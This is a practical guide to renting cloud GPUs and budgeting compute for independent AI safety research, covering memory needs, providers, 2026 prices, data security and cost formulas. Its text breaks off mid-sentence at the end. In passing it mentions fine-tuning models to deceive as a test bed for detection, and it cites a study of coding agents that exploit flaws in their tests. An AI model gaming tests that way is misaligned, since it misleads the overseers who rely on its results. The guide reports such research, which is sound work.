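# Renting cloud GPUs and budgeting compute as an independent AI safety researcher

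## When does a safety researcher need to rent a GPU?

AI safety research often involves running or retraining a model, and most AI systems now train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. GPUs suit neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications that a chip can do in parallel. The large laboratories own clusters of GPUs. Researchers elsewhere usually rent them, including many fellows of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors. Cloud companies rent out GPUs over the internet and charge by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU rented for one hour.

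Renting a GPU can cost little. In June 2025 Stephen Wan, a programmer who had just begun to study machine learning, set out to reproduce the 2019 deep double descent paper by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard. According to OpenAI's summary, the paper found that as a network grows, its error on unseen data first falls, then rises around the size at which the network can barely fit its training data, then falls again. Seeing that curve requires a sweep, which is a set of runs of one experiment with different settings.

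The original sweep covered 64 network sizes at five levels of label noise (deliberately wrong labels), or 320 runs. Wan's companion post, *Reproducing deep double descent*, estimated that this would take nearly five months on a MacBook. Wan cut the plan to seven sizes and three noise levels. Each of the 21 remaining runs needed 4,000 passes over the data at about ten seconds a pass, or 11 hours, so the laptop would still have needed more than nine days. Two rented Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards finished the set in 20 to 22 hours for about $13, according to Wan's *Notes on renting a gpu* (2025).

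That is 40 to 44 GPU-hours, or roughly 60 cents a run. At the same rate, the full grid of 320 runs would have cost about $200, and probably somewhat more, since a larger share of its networks are wide. The $13 covers only one clean pass. Wan also spent three days debugging on and off, repeated the training several times and tried 10 to 15 machines.

The laptop could finish any single run overnight, but Wan needed to rent because there were 21 runs. Researchers who work with language models more often rent because the model does not fit on the machine they own.

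### Why memory usually decides which card to rent

A GPU works at full speed only on data held in its own memory, called VRAM. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of VRAM and moves data between it and the processor at about 1,000 GB per second, according to *Rent NVIDIA RTX 4090 GPUs from $0.89/hr* by Runpod, one of the main rental companies. A slow card only delays a result, but a program that needs more VRAM than the card has usually stops with an out-of-memory error. The rental marketplace Vast.ai therefore advises customers to rule out cards by VRAM before comparing speed (Team Vast, 2026, *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?*).

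Wan's networks were unusual in this respect. Each took up between 0.5 and 1 GB, so he ran many at once on each card and hit the limit of its processor long before the limit of its memory. With a language model, memory runs out first. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training. At the common precision of 16 bits, each one takes 2 bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters (a "7B" model) needs 14 GB for its weights, and a 70B model needs 140 GB.

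Generating text takes memory beyond the weights, because the software keeps intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model has already processed. With long inputs, or many users at once, a 7B model can occupy 20 to 30 GB. Rounding the weights to 4 bits shrinks them to a quarter of their 16-bit size, or 3.5 GB for the 7B model and 35 GB for the 70B model, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The lost accuracy matters more to someone studying the model's internals than to someone who only wants its answers.

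Training is much hungrier. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, break the memory down for Adam, the optimiser that most researchers use to adjust weights during training. For each parameter the GPU must hold:

- the 16-bit weight itself (2 bytes);
- its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weight (2 bytes);
- a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, so that tiny updates do not vanish in rounding (4 bytes);
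- a running average of past gradients (4 bytes);
- a running average of their squares, with which Adam scales each step (4 bytes).

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, eight times what the model needs to run. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 3 GB of weights but needs 24 GB for training. A 7B model needs 112 GB. Some set-ups also keep the gradients at 32 bits, raising the total to 18 bytes per parameter.

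None of this includes the activations, the intermediate values that training keeps to compute gradients. For the same GPT-2, trained on 32 texts of about a thousand tokens at a time, Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at 60 GB. Discarding most of them and recomputing them when needed lowers that to about 8 GB but takes a third more computation. Long texts raise the figure again. DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements*, documentation for a widely used training library, warns that working memory can equal the weights, gradients and optimiser states combined.

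Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the memory needed for full fine-tuning. The researcher freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. These two hold 131,072 numbers in total, 0.8% of the full matrix, and only they need gradients and optimiser states. If the add-on comes to 1% of a 7B model, it takes 70 million × 16 bytes, or 1.1 GB. The frozen weights take another 14 GB, so together they need about 15 GB instead of 112 GB. Activation memory shrinks far less, because the gradient calculation still has to pass back through the whole model.

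The table compares these totals with the memory sizes in Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*, which range from 24 GB to 288 GB per card. The totals exclude activations and other working memory, so each suggested card has some memory to spare.

| Task | Bytes per parameter | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 3.5 GB: many laptops | 35 GB: one 48 GB card |
| Running, 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB: one 24 GB card | 140 GB: two 80 GB cards |
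| LoRA on 16-bit weights | about 2.2 | 15 GB: one 24 GB card for short texts, 48 GB for long ones | 151 GB: one 180 GB card or three of 80 GB |
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 16 | 112 GB: two 80 GB cards | 1,120 GB: sixteen 80 GB cards |

To use two cards as one large one, a researcher needs software that splits the model between them. Runpod notes that each RTX 4090 in a shared machine works with its own 24 GB. For training, ZeRO divides the weights, gradients and optimiser states among the cards, so two 80 GB cards each hold 56 GB of the 7B model's 112 GB. This increases traffic between the cards by about 50%, and one large card is less trouble for a beginner.

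### Matching the research to the hardware

Much interpretability work, which studies how models work internally, needs only modest hardware. In probing, a researcher records a model's activations and trains a simple classifier on them, for example to detect whether the model represents a statement as false. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen pattern to the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Both methods need an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but they don't require training it. A 24 GB card is enough for a 7B model, or 48 GB with long inputs. Disk space can run out before GPU memory does. A typical 7B model has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token at each, so saving the activations from every layer for a million tokens takes about 260 GB, compared with 8 GB for a single layer.

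Researchers use fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) to give a model a deliberate flaw, such as a habit of deceiving, and then test whether their methods detect it. They usually start with LoRA on a 7B or 8B model. For small models, Team Vast suggests an RTX 4090, an RTX 5090 (32 GB) or an A100 (a data-centre card, with 80 GB in the version most providers rent). It adds that a more expensive card may cost less overall if it finishes much sooner.

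Reinforcement learning needs more memory than ordinary fine-tuning. The model generates many answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The GPU has to hold the training state, the working memory for generation, and often a frozen copy of the original model, which is used to keep the trained model from drifting too far. For full fine-tuning of a 7B model, that copy brings the total to 126 GB before any working memory. With LoRA, the frozen weights can serve as the copy, so reinforcement learning on one 80 GB card is realistic. It still takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to generate its own training data as it goes.

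A researcher doesn't need to rent a GPU to evaluate closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and sell access by the token through an API, an interface that programs call over the internet. A researcher testing whether such a model will lie under pressure can run the whole study from a laptop and spend the compute budget on API calls.

### What to try before renting

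A laptop is the right place to write and debug code, even for a project that will later move to a rented GPU. Wan developed his training script that way. If a model fits in the laptop's memory and the whole set of runs finishes overnight, there is little reason to rent a GPU.

Free notebook services such as Google Colab and Kaggle provide a GPU through the browser. They limit session length and don't guarantee a particular card, and the free GPUs have generally been older models with about 16 GB of memory. These services are adequate for learning and for probing a small model, but poorly suited to a sweep that must run unattended for a day.

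Managed fine-tuning services are a middle option between using an API and renting a GPU. With Tinker, sold by Thinking Machines, users write their own training algorithm and the service runs it across its GPUs (DeepLearning.AI, *Fine-Tuning Simplified*). Training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, costs $0.44 per million tokens. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that this is two to four times the cost of the GPU time alone, though Huynh writes for Beam, a competitor that sells GPU time. Even if the estimate is right, training on 10 million tokens costs $4.40 on Tinker against perhaps $1 to $2 for the GPU time, a small premium for avoiding the set-up.

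The advantage is clear for very large models. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion parameters, at $1.50 per million training tokens, so the same 10 million tokens cost $15. Someone who rented the hardware would need at least 1,188 GB of memory for the 16-bit weights, or five of the largest cards on Runpod's list, at about $45 an hour in total. But an interface for training and sampling is little use to a researcher who needs to read or alter activations. That work still requires a rented or purchased machine.

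The developers of a few closed models also offer fine-tuning. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* listed o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, at $100 per hour of training. At that rate, fine-tuning o4-mini makes sense only when the research question is about that model in particular.

### Renting or buying

Wan was surprised by how badly buying a GPU compared with renting one. He put the price of an RTX 4090 at $4,700 and the rent at $0.27 an hour, so the purchase would take about 17,400 hours, or nearly two years of continuous use, to pay for itself. His purchase price looks high, though. BestValueGPU's *RTX 4090 Price*, a tracker page from around the end of 2025, listed the card at $2,755 new and $2,199 used. At the used price, buying breaks even after eleven months of continuous use.

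Both prices have since changed. Nvidia no longer makes the 4090, so the fair comparison is now its successor, the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999. Tom's Hardware reported in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026) that the cheapest one cost $4,288 by August 2026, and in *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* that the lowest price at the retailer Newegg was $6,599 by 15 November. In early December, Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* listed the card at $0.69 an hour on its cheaper tier, Community Cloud, and $1.39 on Secure Cloud.

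| Card | To buy | To rent, per hour | Break-even | Running day and night | At 20 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, Wan's figures, June 2025 | $4,700 | $0.27 | 17,400 hours | 24 months | 17 years |
| RTX 5090, late 2026, cheaper tier | $6,599 | $0.69 | 9,560 hours | 13 months | 9 years |
| RTX 5090, late 2026, dearer tier | $6,599 | $1.39 | 4,750 hours | 6.5 months | 4.6 years |

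So the case for buying is stronger than it was for Wan, even at more than three times the launch price, because rents have climbed too. But the simple division leaves out the costs of power and the rest of the computer. The 5090 draws up to 575 watts, which at an assumed $0.20 per kilowatt-hour adds 11.5 cents an hour and raises the break-even point from 13 months to 16. A parts list for the rest of the computer, posted by a reader in February 2026 under Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026), came to about $1,500, which raises it to 19 months.

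Resale, however, can reduce the cost of owning a card. Tom's Hardware found that the previous generation had largely held its value, and an owner who recovers half the card's price gets back $3,300. But owners can't count on that. Schilling reported in *GeForce RTX 5090*, on the German site Hardwareluxx, that 5090 prices were already falling again at the end of November.

For most people, the choice between renting and buying depends on how many hours they will use the card. Renting a 5090 nonstop for three months, which few research projects do, costs about $1,500 on the cheaper tier and $3,000 on the more expensive one. Buying one also limits the researcher to 32 GB, which is plenty for probing a 7B model but not enough to run a 70B model at 16 bits. Someone who rents can use the small card for most of the work and an 80 GB card for the week that needs it. Buying makes sense for someone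 who expects to keep one card busy most of the day for well over a year, on models that fit in its memory.

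## Which provider should one use, and what does it cost?

Five companies cover most of what an independent researcher needs. Vast.ai is usually the cheapest and suits small experiments that involve nothing confidential. Runpod, Lambda and Nebius charge more for machines in professional data centres, though Runpod also has a cheaper tier. Modal sells serverless GPUs, which means it runs a function on a GPU and charges for the running time. This works well for a sweep of many short runs.

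### How the providers differ

Vast.ai is a GPU marketplace where separate owners rent out their machines. It offers more than 20,000 GPUs, and a new customer can start with $5 of credit, according to Vast.ai's *Rent GPUs*. The machines vary a great deal. Gade writes in *How to get GPUs and make them brrrrrr*, an undated guide for researchers, that customers are renting an individual's GPU.

Researchers disagree about how reliable these machines are. *Vast.ai*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls reliability unpredictable and gives the company a Bronze rating, the lowest they still recommend. Gade used about 200 GPU-hours without an interruption. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because if interruptions came every 67 hours on average, one customer in twenty would get through 200 hours without any. Either way, a run of several days needs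 regular checkpoints (saved copies of its progress).

Runpod's Secure Cloud uses professional data centres, while its Community Cloud resembles a marketplace and costs about 40% less. Community machines can have slow network connections, which delay jobs that start by downloading a large model. Runpod removed the Community prices from its main price page between 21 November and 2 December 2026, but the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index*, a price tracker, still listed Community offers on 3 December.

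Lambda and Nebius are conventional GPU clouds that own or control the hardware they rent out. Neither offers consumer gaming cards. Lambda rents its machines first come, first served, so the one a researcher wants may be unavailable. Availability was a problem across the industry in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) described "high prices, and almost no availability".

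On Modal, the researcher writes an ordinary Python function and specifies the GPU and software it needs. Modal starts a machine, runs the function and shuts the machine down, so the researcher doesn't have to manage it. The free plan allows 10 GPUs at once, and a $250-a-month plan allows 50. Modal is less convenient for exploratory work in which a researcher keeps a model loaded for hours and tries things by hand.

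### Current prices

The table shows hourly prices per GPU. The H100, H200 and B200 are Nvidia's successors to the A100, with 80, 141 and 180 GB of VRAM. The figures come from Runpod's price page, Lambda's *AI cloud pricing*, Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* and Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product*. Vast.ai's prices change from hour to hour, so its row uses the cheapest offers in a third-party tracker, Costbench's *All Vast.ai Plans & Pricing*.

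| Provider and date (2026) | RTX 4090 | A100 | H100 SXM | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, August (Costbench) | from $0.33 | from $0.77 | from $1.92 | from $3.93 | from $5.94 |
| Runpod Community, 21 November | not listed | from $1.39 | from $2.69 | from $3.59 | not listed |
| Runpod Secure, 2 December | $0.89 | $2.19 | $4.39 | $5.29 | $8.99 |
| Lambda, 15 October | none | $1.99 (40 GB) | $4.29 | none | $6.99 |
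| Nebius, 25 November | none | none | $4.50 | $5.40 | $8.50 |
| Modal, 4 December | none | $2.69 | $4.29 | $4.99 | $7.49 |

The PCIe version of the H100 is slower than the SXM version but has the same 80 GB of memory and costs a third less, at $2.89 on Runpod's Secure Cloud. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB, is another option for anyone who needs memory more than speed. Nebius rents it for $1.80, Runpod for $2.69 and Modal for $3.39.

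Modal charges separately for CPU cores and RAM, which Runpod includes in its GPU price. Eight cores and 64 GiB of RAM add about 89 cents an hour, bringing an H100 on Modal to about $5.18 an hour, 18% more than on Runpod's Secure Cloud. The gap used to be wider. In April Modal charged $3.95 for the GPU alone, and in July Runpod's price was $2.99. For many researchers the premium is worth paying, because Modal saves them hours of setting up machines. Lambda and Nebius quote prices before tax, and in much of Europe VAT adds about a fifth.

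### Why prices rose in 2026, and why the indices disagree

Every provider whose earlier prices are on record now charges more:

- Between January and October, Lambda raised the price per GPU on its eight-GPU machines by a third, from $2.99 to $3.99 for the H100 and from $4.99 to $6.69 for the B200.
- Runpod's July prices, as recorded in *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?*, were $2.99 for the H100 SXM, $4.39 for the H200 and $5.89 for the B200. By 2 December they had gone up by 47%, 21% and 53%. A full dollar of the B200's increase came after 21 November.
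- Nebius charged $5.50 for a B200 in one of its regions in May, compared with $8.50 in November.
- Modal's increases since April have been smaller, at 9% for the H100 and 20% for the B200.

Demand from AI companies is the most likely cause of rising GPU rents. Tunguz, an investor, reported in April that one index of B200 rents had more than doubled in six weeks, from $2.31 to $4.95, and that price jumps tended to coincide with major model releases, though this is only a correlation.

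Prices seem to have risen less for older cards. Sarı (2026), who tracks posted prices at 75 providers, found that the median for the newest cards rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For a middle group that includes the A100, H100 and RTX 4090, it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. But the mix of listings behind those medians changes from month to month, which can hide increases at a particular company. For example, Lambda's 40 GB A100 cost $1.29 in April 2025, according to Lambda's *Instance Pricing*, and $1.99 in October 2026, an increase of 54%.

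Published indices of GPU rental prices can differ a lot on the same day. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 one index put the H100 at $2.74 an hour and another at $3.53. The lower figure was based on completed rentals and gave more weight to large ones, whose buyers can often negotiate. The higher one was the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers. Other indices mix the two approaches. SemiAnalysis, for example, combines posted prices with surveys of contracts, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

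Someone renting one GPU by credit card pays the advertised price, so the higher figure is closer to what they will see, but even that is only a rough guide. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $6.88 an hour for the H200, well above the $4.99 to $5.40 that Runpod, Nebius and Modal charge. Automated trackers also contain obvious errors. On 3 December, one tracker of Runpod's Community offers listed an H200 at $0.50 an hour, 86% below its usual price. A budget should start from the current price on the chosen provider's own page.

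### On-demand or interruptible?

A customer keeps an on-demand instance until they shut it down. An interruptible instance costs less, but the provider may take it back at short notice. Vast.ai's *GPU Pricing* puts the discount at more than 50%. Nebius advertises interruptible H100s from $0.79, compared with $4.50 on demand, but $0.79 is the minimum, and the actual price can change every 15 minutes. Runpod no longer sells interruptible machines. Modal may interrupt work run at its standard price, and it charges three times as much for a guarantee that it won't.

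At half the on-demand price, a job on an interruptible instance would have to redo all its work to cost as much as an on-demand run. Interruptions usually waste much less than that if the program saves checkpoints and can resume from them. If it saves every 30 minutes, each interruption loses 15 minutes of work on average, plus the time to start another machine. Interruptible instances are therefore a good choice for long training runs, but not for work the evening before a deadline.

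### A session from start to finish

The steps below describe a sweep on Runpod. They are much the same on Vast.ai, Lambda and Nebius.

1. Create a network volume, which is storage that outlives the rented machine, in a data centre that has the right GPUs. Attach a cheap machine without a GPU and use it to download the model and data.
2. Choose a GPU machine, first by VRAM and then by price. On Vast.ai, Gade also checks the disk size, the download speed and the longest rental the owner allows.
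3. Select a container image, a saved software environment that the machine loads at the start, and attach the volume. An image with PyTorch already installed saves time on every later machine. On Lambda, customers choose their storage on the launch screen and then wait 3 to 15 minutes, according to Nous Research's *Lambda Labs Gpu Cloud*.
4. Connect with SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. SSH uses a pair of keys: the provider gets the public one, and the private one stays on the laptop. The editor VS Code can open remote files over the same connection.
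5. Start tmux, a program that keeps jobs running after the laptop disconnects, and check that PyTorch can find the GPU.
6. Run the real job on one GPU for a few minutes. Note the memory use and the time per step, save a checkpoint, stop the job and make sure it resumes.
7. Start the sweep on as many machines as needed. A tool such as Weights & Biases can hand each machine its next setting and collect the results.
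8. Save the results to the volume, copy the important ones to the laptop and delete every GPU machine. Then look at the provider's website to confirm that none is still running.

People often skip step 6, but it is the cheapest place to find a bug. A mistake that costs 40 cents on one GPU costs about $13 on 32.

Because providers charge by the second or minute, running a sweep in parallel costs little extra. Two GPUs for eight hours and 32 GPUs for half an hour both come to 16 GPU-hours, or about $70 for H100s on Runpod's Secure Cloud. If each machine takes five minutes to start, 32 machines waste 2.7 GPU-hours, or about $12. In exchange, the researcher gets the results early enough to run another experiment the same day.

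On Modal, a few lines of code replace most of these steps. The program specifies the container image, GPU and storage volume, and a single command starts one copy of the function for each setting. The free plan is limited to 10 GPUs, so the same 16 GPU-hours take about an hour and 40 minutes.

### How people lose money and files

Forgetting to shut a machine down is the most obvious mistake. An idle H100 on Runpod's Secure Cloud costs $44 for ten hours overnight and $277 from 6 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday. A script can shut the machine down when its last run finishes. Keeping only a small prepaid balance in the account also helps.

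What "shutting down" a machine means depends on the provider. Nebius and Runpod both let customers stop a machine overnight without deleting it, though Runpod's price list shows that disks cost twice the normal rate while a machine is stopped. Rosser's *Speedrunning a Mech Interp Research Setup*, written for applicants to work with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, recommends Nebius partly for this feature but wrongly says that other providers don't offer it. Stopping a machine also gives up its GPU, and there may be none free when the researcher comes back.

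Lambda bills only while an instance is running, but its API description mentions launching, restarting and terminating machines, not pausing them, so anything worth keeping should go on a separate filesystem. On Vast.ai, it is safest to assume that you still pay for a stopped machine's disk and that deleting a machine also deletes its files. Gade copies results to Amazon's S3 storage service for that reason.

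The next table shows the cost of storing 200 GB for a month with no GPU running. The Lambda figure uses a 2024 rate from the company's *Train & fine-tune models on a GPU cloud built for AI workloads* and may be out of date.

| Storage | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Runpod, disk of a stopped machine | $40 |
| Runpod, standard network volume | $14 |
| Nebius, disk of a stopped machine | $11 to $24, depending on the type |
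| Lambda, shared filesystem | $40 |
| Modal, volume | free (the first 1 TiB costs nothing) |

Stopping a machine saves money, because a month of storage at $40 costs less than leaving an H100 idle for one night. A network volume is better for keeping files on Runpod longer than a few days, because it lets the researcher delete the machine entirely.

A Runpod network volume works only with GPUs in its own data centre. If that site has run out of H100s, the researcher has to wait, use a different card or copy everything somewhere else. It is therefore worth checking which sites usually have the right GPU in stock before creating a volume. Keeping a second copy of the most important files in ordinary object storage also lets the researcher move. Nebius charges about 1.5 cents per GiB per month for object storage, and about 1.5 cents for each GiB downloaded.

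Downloading models on an expensive GPU machine is a smaller but very common waste. At 100 MB per second, a 70B model (140 GB) takes 23 minutes to download, during which two idle H100s cost $3.40. At 20 MB per second, it takes nearly two hours and costs $17. If every machine in a sweep downloads the model, this cost recurs each time. With a network volume, one download on a cheap machine is enough.

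### What to keep off a rented machine

Whoever controls a physical computer can, in principle, read its disk and memory. Encrypting the disk helps if someone steals the disk, but a running program needs its data unencrypted. It therefore matters who owns the computer and how much reason there is to trust them.

Nanos and colleagues noted that Vast.ai shows which country a machine is in but not who runs it, though customers can restrict their search to a "secure cloud" of vetted data centres. Runpod says it isolates customers from one another, wipes data between them and encrypts it in storage and in transit, and it directs customers with legal requirements to Secure Cloud. Lambda says its customers don't share hardware, and it holds SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates, which show that outside auditors have checked a company's security practices. Modal and Vast.ai also have SOC 2, but Vast.ai's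 certificate covers the company and not necessarily every owner who rents out a machine through it.

Who owns a rented machine matters little for work with public models and datasets. Three kinds of data should stay off machines with unknown owners: personal information about study participants, anything a lab or collaborator has shared in confidence, and unpublished test questions, which lose their value if they end up in a model's training data.

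Passwords and keys deserve more care than data, because a thief can use them elsewhere. In Rosser's guide, the reader creates an SSH key on the rented machine and adds it to their GitHub account. Anyone who copies that key can read and change every repository the account can reach. A commenter on the guide objected to this and suggested a safer arrangement, in which the researcher creates a second, empty repository on the rented machine and sends the code to it from their laptop. Changes come back the same way, and only the laptop connects to GitHub.

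A simpler option is a GitHub deploy key, which gives access to a single repository and is read-only unless the owner allows writing. For paid model APIs, the researcher can likewise create a separate key for each project, with a low spending limit to cap the loss if the key is stolen, and cancel it when the project ends.

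## How much compute should a project budget for?

A study of small open models can cost less than $100 in compute, while reinforcement learning on larger ones can cost more than $40,000. An experiment plan narrows that range, because the bill follows from a few quantities that a researcher can estimate in advance:

GPU cost = final runs × GPUs per run × hours per run × exploration multiplier × idle allowance × price per GPU-hour

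Total budget = (GPU cost + storage + API calls) × (1 + contingency)

Final runs are the ones whose results appear in the write-up. The exploration multiplier accounts for all other runs. It is the project's total GPU-hours divided by the GPU-hours used by the final runs. The idle allowance covers time when a machine is on but not computing, for example while the researcher fixes a bug. The contingency covers errors in the other estimates.

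Suppose a researcher plans to fine-tune a small model in five ways, with three random seeds each. That makes 15 final runs, which take 30 GPU-hours at two hours each on one H100. A multiplier of 6 raises the total to 180 GPU-hours, and adding 20% for idle time brings it to 216. At $3 an hour, close to the current price of the slower PCIe version of the H100, the GPUs cost $648, of which the final runs account for $90. With $150 for storage and $300 for API calls, the subtotal is $1,098, and a 25% contingency brings the budget to about $1,370.

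The contingency comes to $274. The table shows how far it goes when one of the estimates turns out wrong.

| What happens | GPU cost | Total spent | Left from the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $648 | $1,098 | $274 |
| GPU price rises 35% | $875 | $1,325 | $48 |
| GPU price rises 160% | $1,685 | $2,135 | $762 short |
| Multiplier is 8, not 6 | $864 | $1,314 | $58 |
| Runs take 3 hours, not 2 | $972 | $1,422 | $50 short |
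| Multiplier is 8 and price rises 35% | $1,166 | $1,616 | $244 short |

If nothing else goes wrong, the contingency can absorb a price rise of up to 42%. That would have covered Lambda's 2026 increase, but not quite Runpod's 47% increase for the H100 SXM. The 160% roughly matches the two-year rise in the median price of the newest cards. Anyone who writes a budget months before spending it should therefore state GPU-hours as well as dollars, so it is easy to reprice.

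### How large is the exploration multiplier?

The 6 in the example is a guess, and there is little evidence for a better number. Some machine-learning conferences use a submission checklist to ask authors whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, but many papers give only the compute for those experiments.

Among papers that report compute for both the published experiments and the whole project, the multiplier from the first to the second varies widely. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) lists about 200 GPU-hours for its published experiments and 300 for the whole project, a multiplier of 1.5. For the original experiments in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), unreported runs used about as much compute as the main ones, so the multiplier was about 2. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel,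 Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can detect a concept that researchers have inserted into its activations. The project used about 600 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of them for the final experiments, so its multiplier was about 5.

The most detailed record comes from outside safety research. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of Moshi, a speech model built by the French laboratory Kyutai. Developing its fairly standard text model took 6.5 times the compute of the final training run. The main speech model was much more novel, and developing it took about 40 times the compute of its final run.

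A ratio of 40 is too high for the formula, though, because it counts only the final training run as output. Excluding the text model, final training took just under 4% of Moshi's compute, and the ablations (runs that remove one component to see whether it matters) and safety analyses in Kyutai's paper took another 11%. Counting all of these as published results gives a multiplier of about 7.

The multiplier can be very low when the published result is itself an enormous sweep. In the original version of *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pilots, calibration and failed runs took only about 1,000 of 48,000 H100-hours. Few independent researchers run sweeps that large. Based on rough values from a handful of projects, a multiplier of 2 seems reasonable for repeating a known method on a new model, and 5 to 7 for a new method.

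Budgets for API calls also need a multiplier to cover exploratory runs. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), a project in which Claude agents did the searching, cost about $17,500 at list prices. Exploratory runs accounted for about $4,500 of the roughly $5,000 spent on its visual cortex experiments, so the total was about 10 times the cost of the remaining runs. Exploring with a cheaper model can reduce this expense. In another part of the project, the same 34 runs cost $449 with Claude Opus 5.5, $102 with Sonnet 5.5 and $71 with Haiku 5.5.

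It also makes sense to keep some money for experiments added after peer review. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* used roughly 4,200 GPU-hours on such experiments, although a typical training run took only about six.

### How a pilot run replaces the guesses

The researcher runs one setting from start to finish as a pilot, on the card intended for the final runs. The pilot measures the running time, peak memory use, size of the saved files and number of API tokens. In the example, it would cost about $6 and would show whether the runs take three hours instead of two, an underestimate large enough to use up the contingency.

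Pilots matter as much for API spending. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that exploit flaws in their tests, involved no training but cost $38,904 in API charges. One agent accounted for $30,192 of that. It cost about $51 a run, while another agent that did nearly as many runs cost $3 a run. Ten trial runs of each would have shown the difference for under $550.

Repeating the pilot with a few different seeds shows how much results vary by chance, which determines how many final runs the project needs. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs per setting is 16 × (spread ÷ effect)², where the spread is the standard deviation between seeds and the effect is the smallest difference worth detecting. If the standard deviation in accuracy is one percentage point, detecting a two-point difference takes about four runs per setting, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 16. With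 five settings, that comes to about 20 or 80 final runs.

Running each setting only once saves money but is risky. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which single-run comparisons missed three out of four real improvements and found a false one about a tenth of the time. The paper's own study of safety classifiers used up to 15 seeds per setting. It cost only $88.60 for 109 GPU-hours on rented RTX 4090s because the models had 400 million parameters.

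A researcher can track the exploration multiplier during a project by logging each run as exploratory or final, but can't measure it from a pilot. Someone who has used 120 GPU-hours on exploration and is about to start 30 GPU-hours of final runs already has a multiplier of 5, because the total will be 150 GPU-hours.

### What MATS fellows receive and spend

The compute allowance that MATS gives each fellow is a useful check on a researcher's own budget. In the January to March 2026 cohort, it was $1,000 per fellow per week. One fellow in that cohort reported that he and a teammate asked for $3,000 more. If they received that and used everything, the two of them spent $27,000 in 12 weeks.

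According to the same fellow, a few people doing reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 each in three months. At the $2.99 per GPU-hour that Lambda charged for H100s in January, $40,000 would rent six or seven of them day and night for the whole programme, although some of the money probably went on API calls.

The allowance has since grown. For summer 2026, MATS advertised $12,000 for 12 weeks, the same $1,000 a week as before. The fellow later added that the summer cohort would get $2,000 a week, to encourage more ambitious projects. Most likely, MATS doubled the allowance after publishing the advertisement, which had a January deadline. The autumn offer of $8,000 a month, or about $1,840 a week, is consistent with this. For winter 2027, MATS offers up to twice that on its technical tracks.

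| Cohort | Compute allowance | Per week | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | $1,000 a week | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Summer 2026, as advertised | $12,000 in total | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| Summer 2026, as reported later | $2,000 a week | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Autumn 2026 (10 weeks) | $8,000 a month | $1,840 | about $18,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | up to $8,000 a month | up to $1,840 | up to about $22,000 |
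| Winter 2027, technical | up to $16,000 a month | up to $3,680 | up to about $44,000 |

Higher GPU prices have offset part of the increase, but not most of it. At Runpod's current price of $4.39 an hour per H100, $16,000 a month pays for about five H100s running around the clock.

MATS pays for rented GPUs and API calls to closed models. It also paid for the early-2026 fellow's $200-a-month subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The stipend, housing, meals and travel are separate. An independent researcher who copies the MATS figure should check whether their budget includes coding tools, which can cost as much as the storage.

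### Can researchers pay for their own compute?

People with direct experience disagree about how much compute a project needs. One interpretability mentor at MATS has told newcomers that the field is unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of free teaching material, quick feedback and modest compute needs. The early-2026 fellow had expected to pay for his experiments from his salary. After the programme he concluded that this was largely impossible and that serious work needs funding, though he admitted that his team could have been more frugal.

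Much of the disagreement arises because the mentor and the fellow are describing different kinds of work. The mentor recommends starting with exercises on GPT-2 Small, which runs on a laptop, and then doing projects of one to five days. The fellow was describing a full research project with a 12-week limit, in which he trained many versions of a model.

But the question remains open for someone who has learned the basics and wants to publish. Here the published figures for interpretability range over a factor of about 100:

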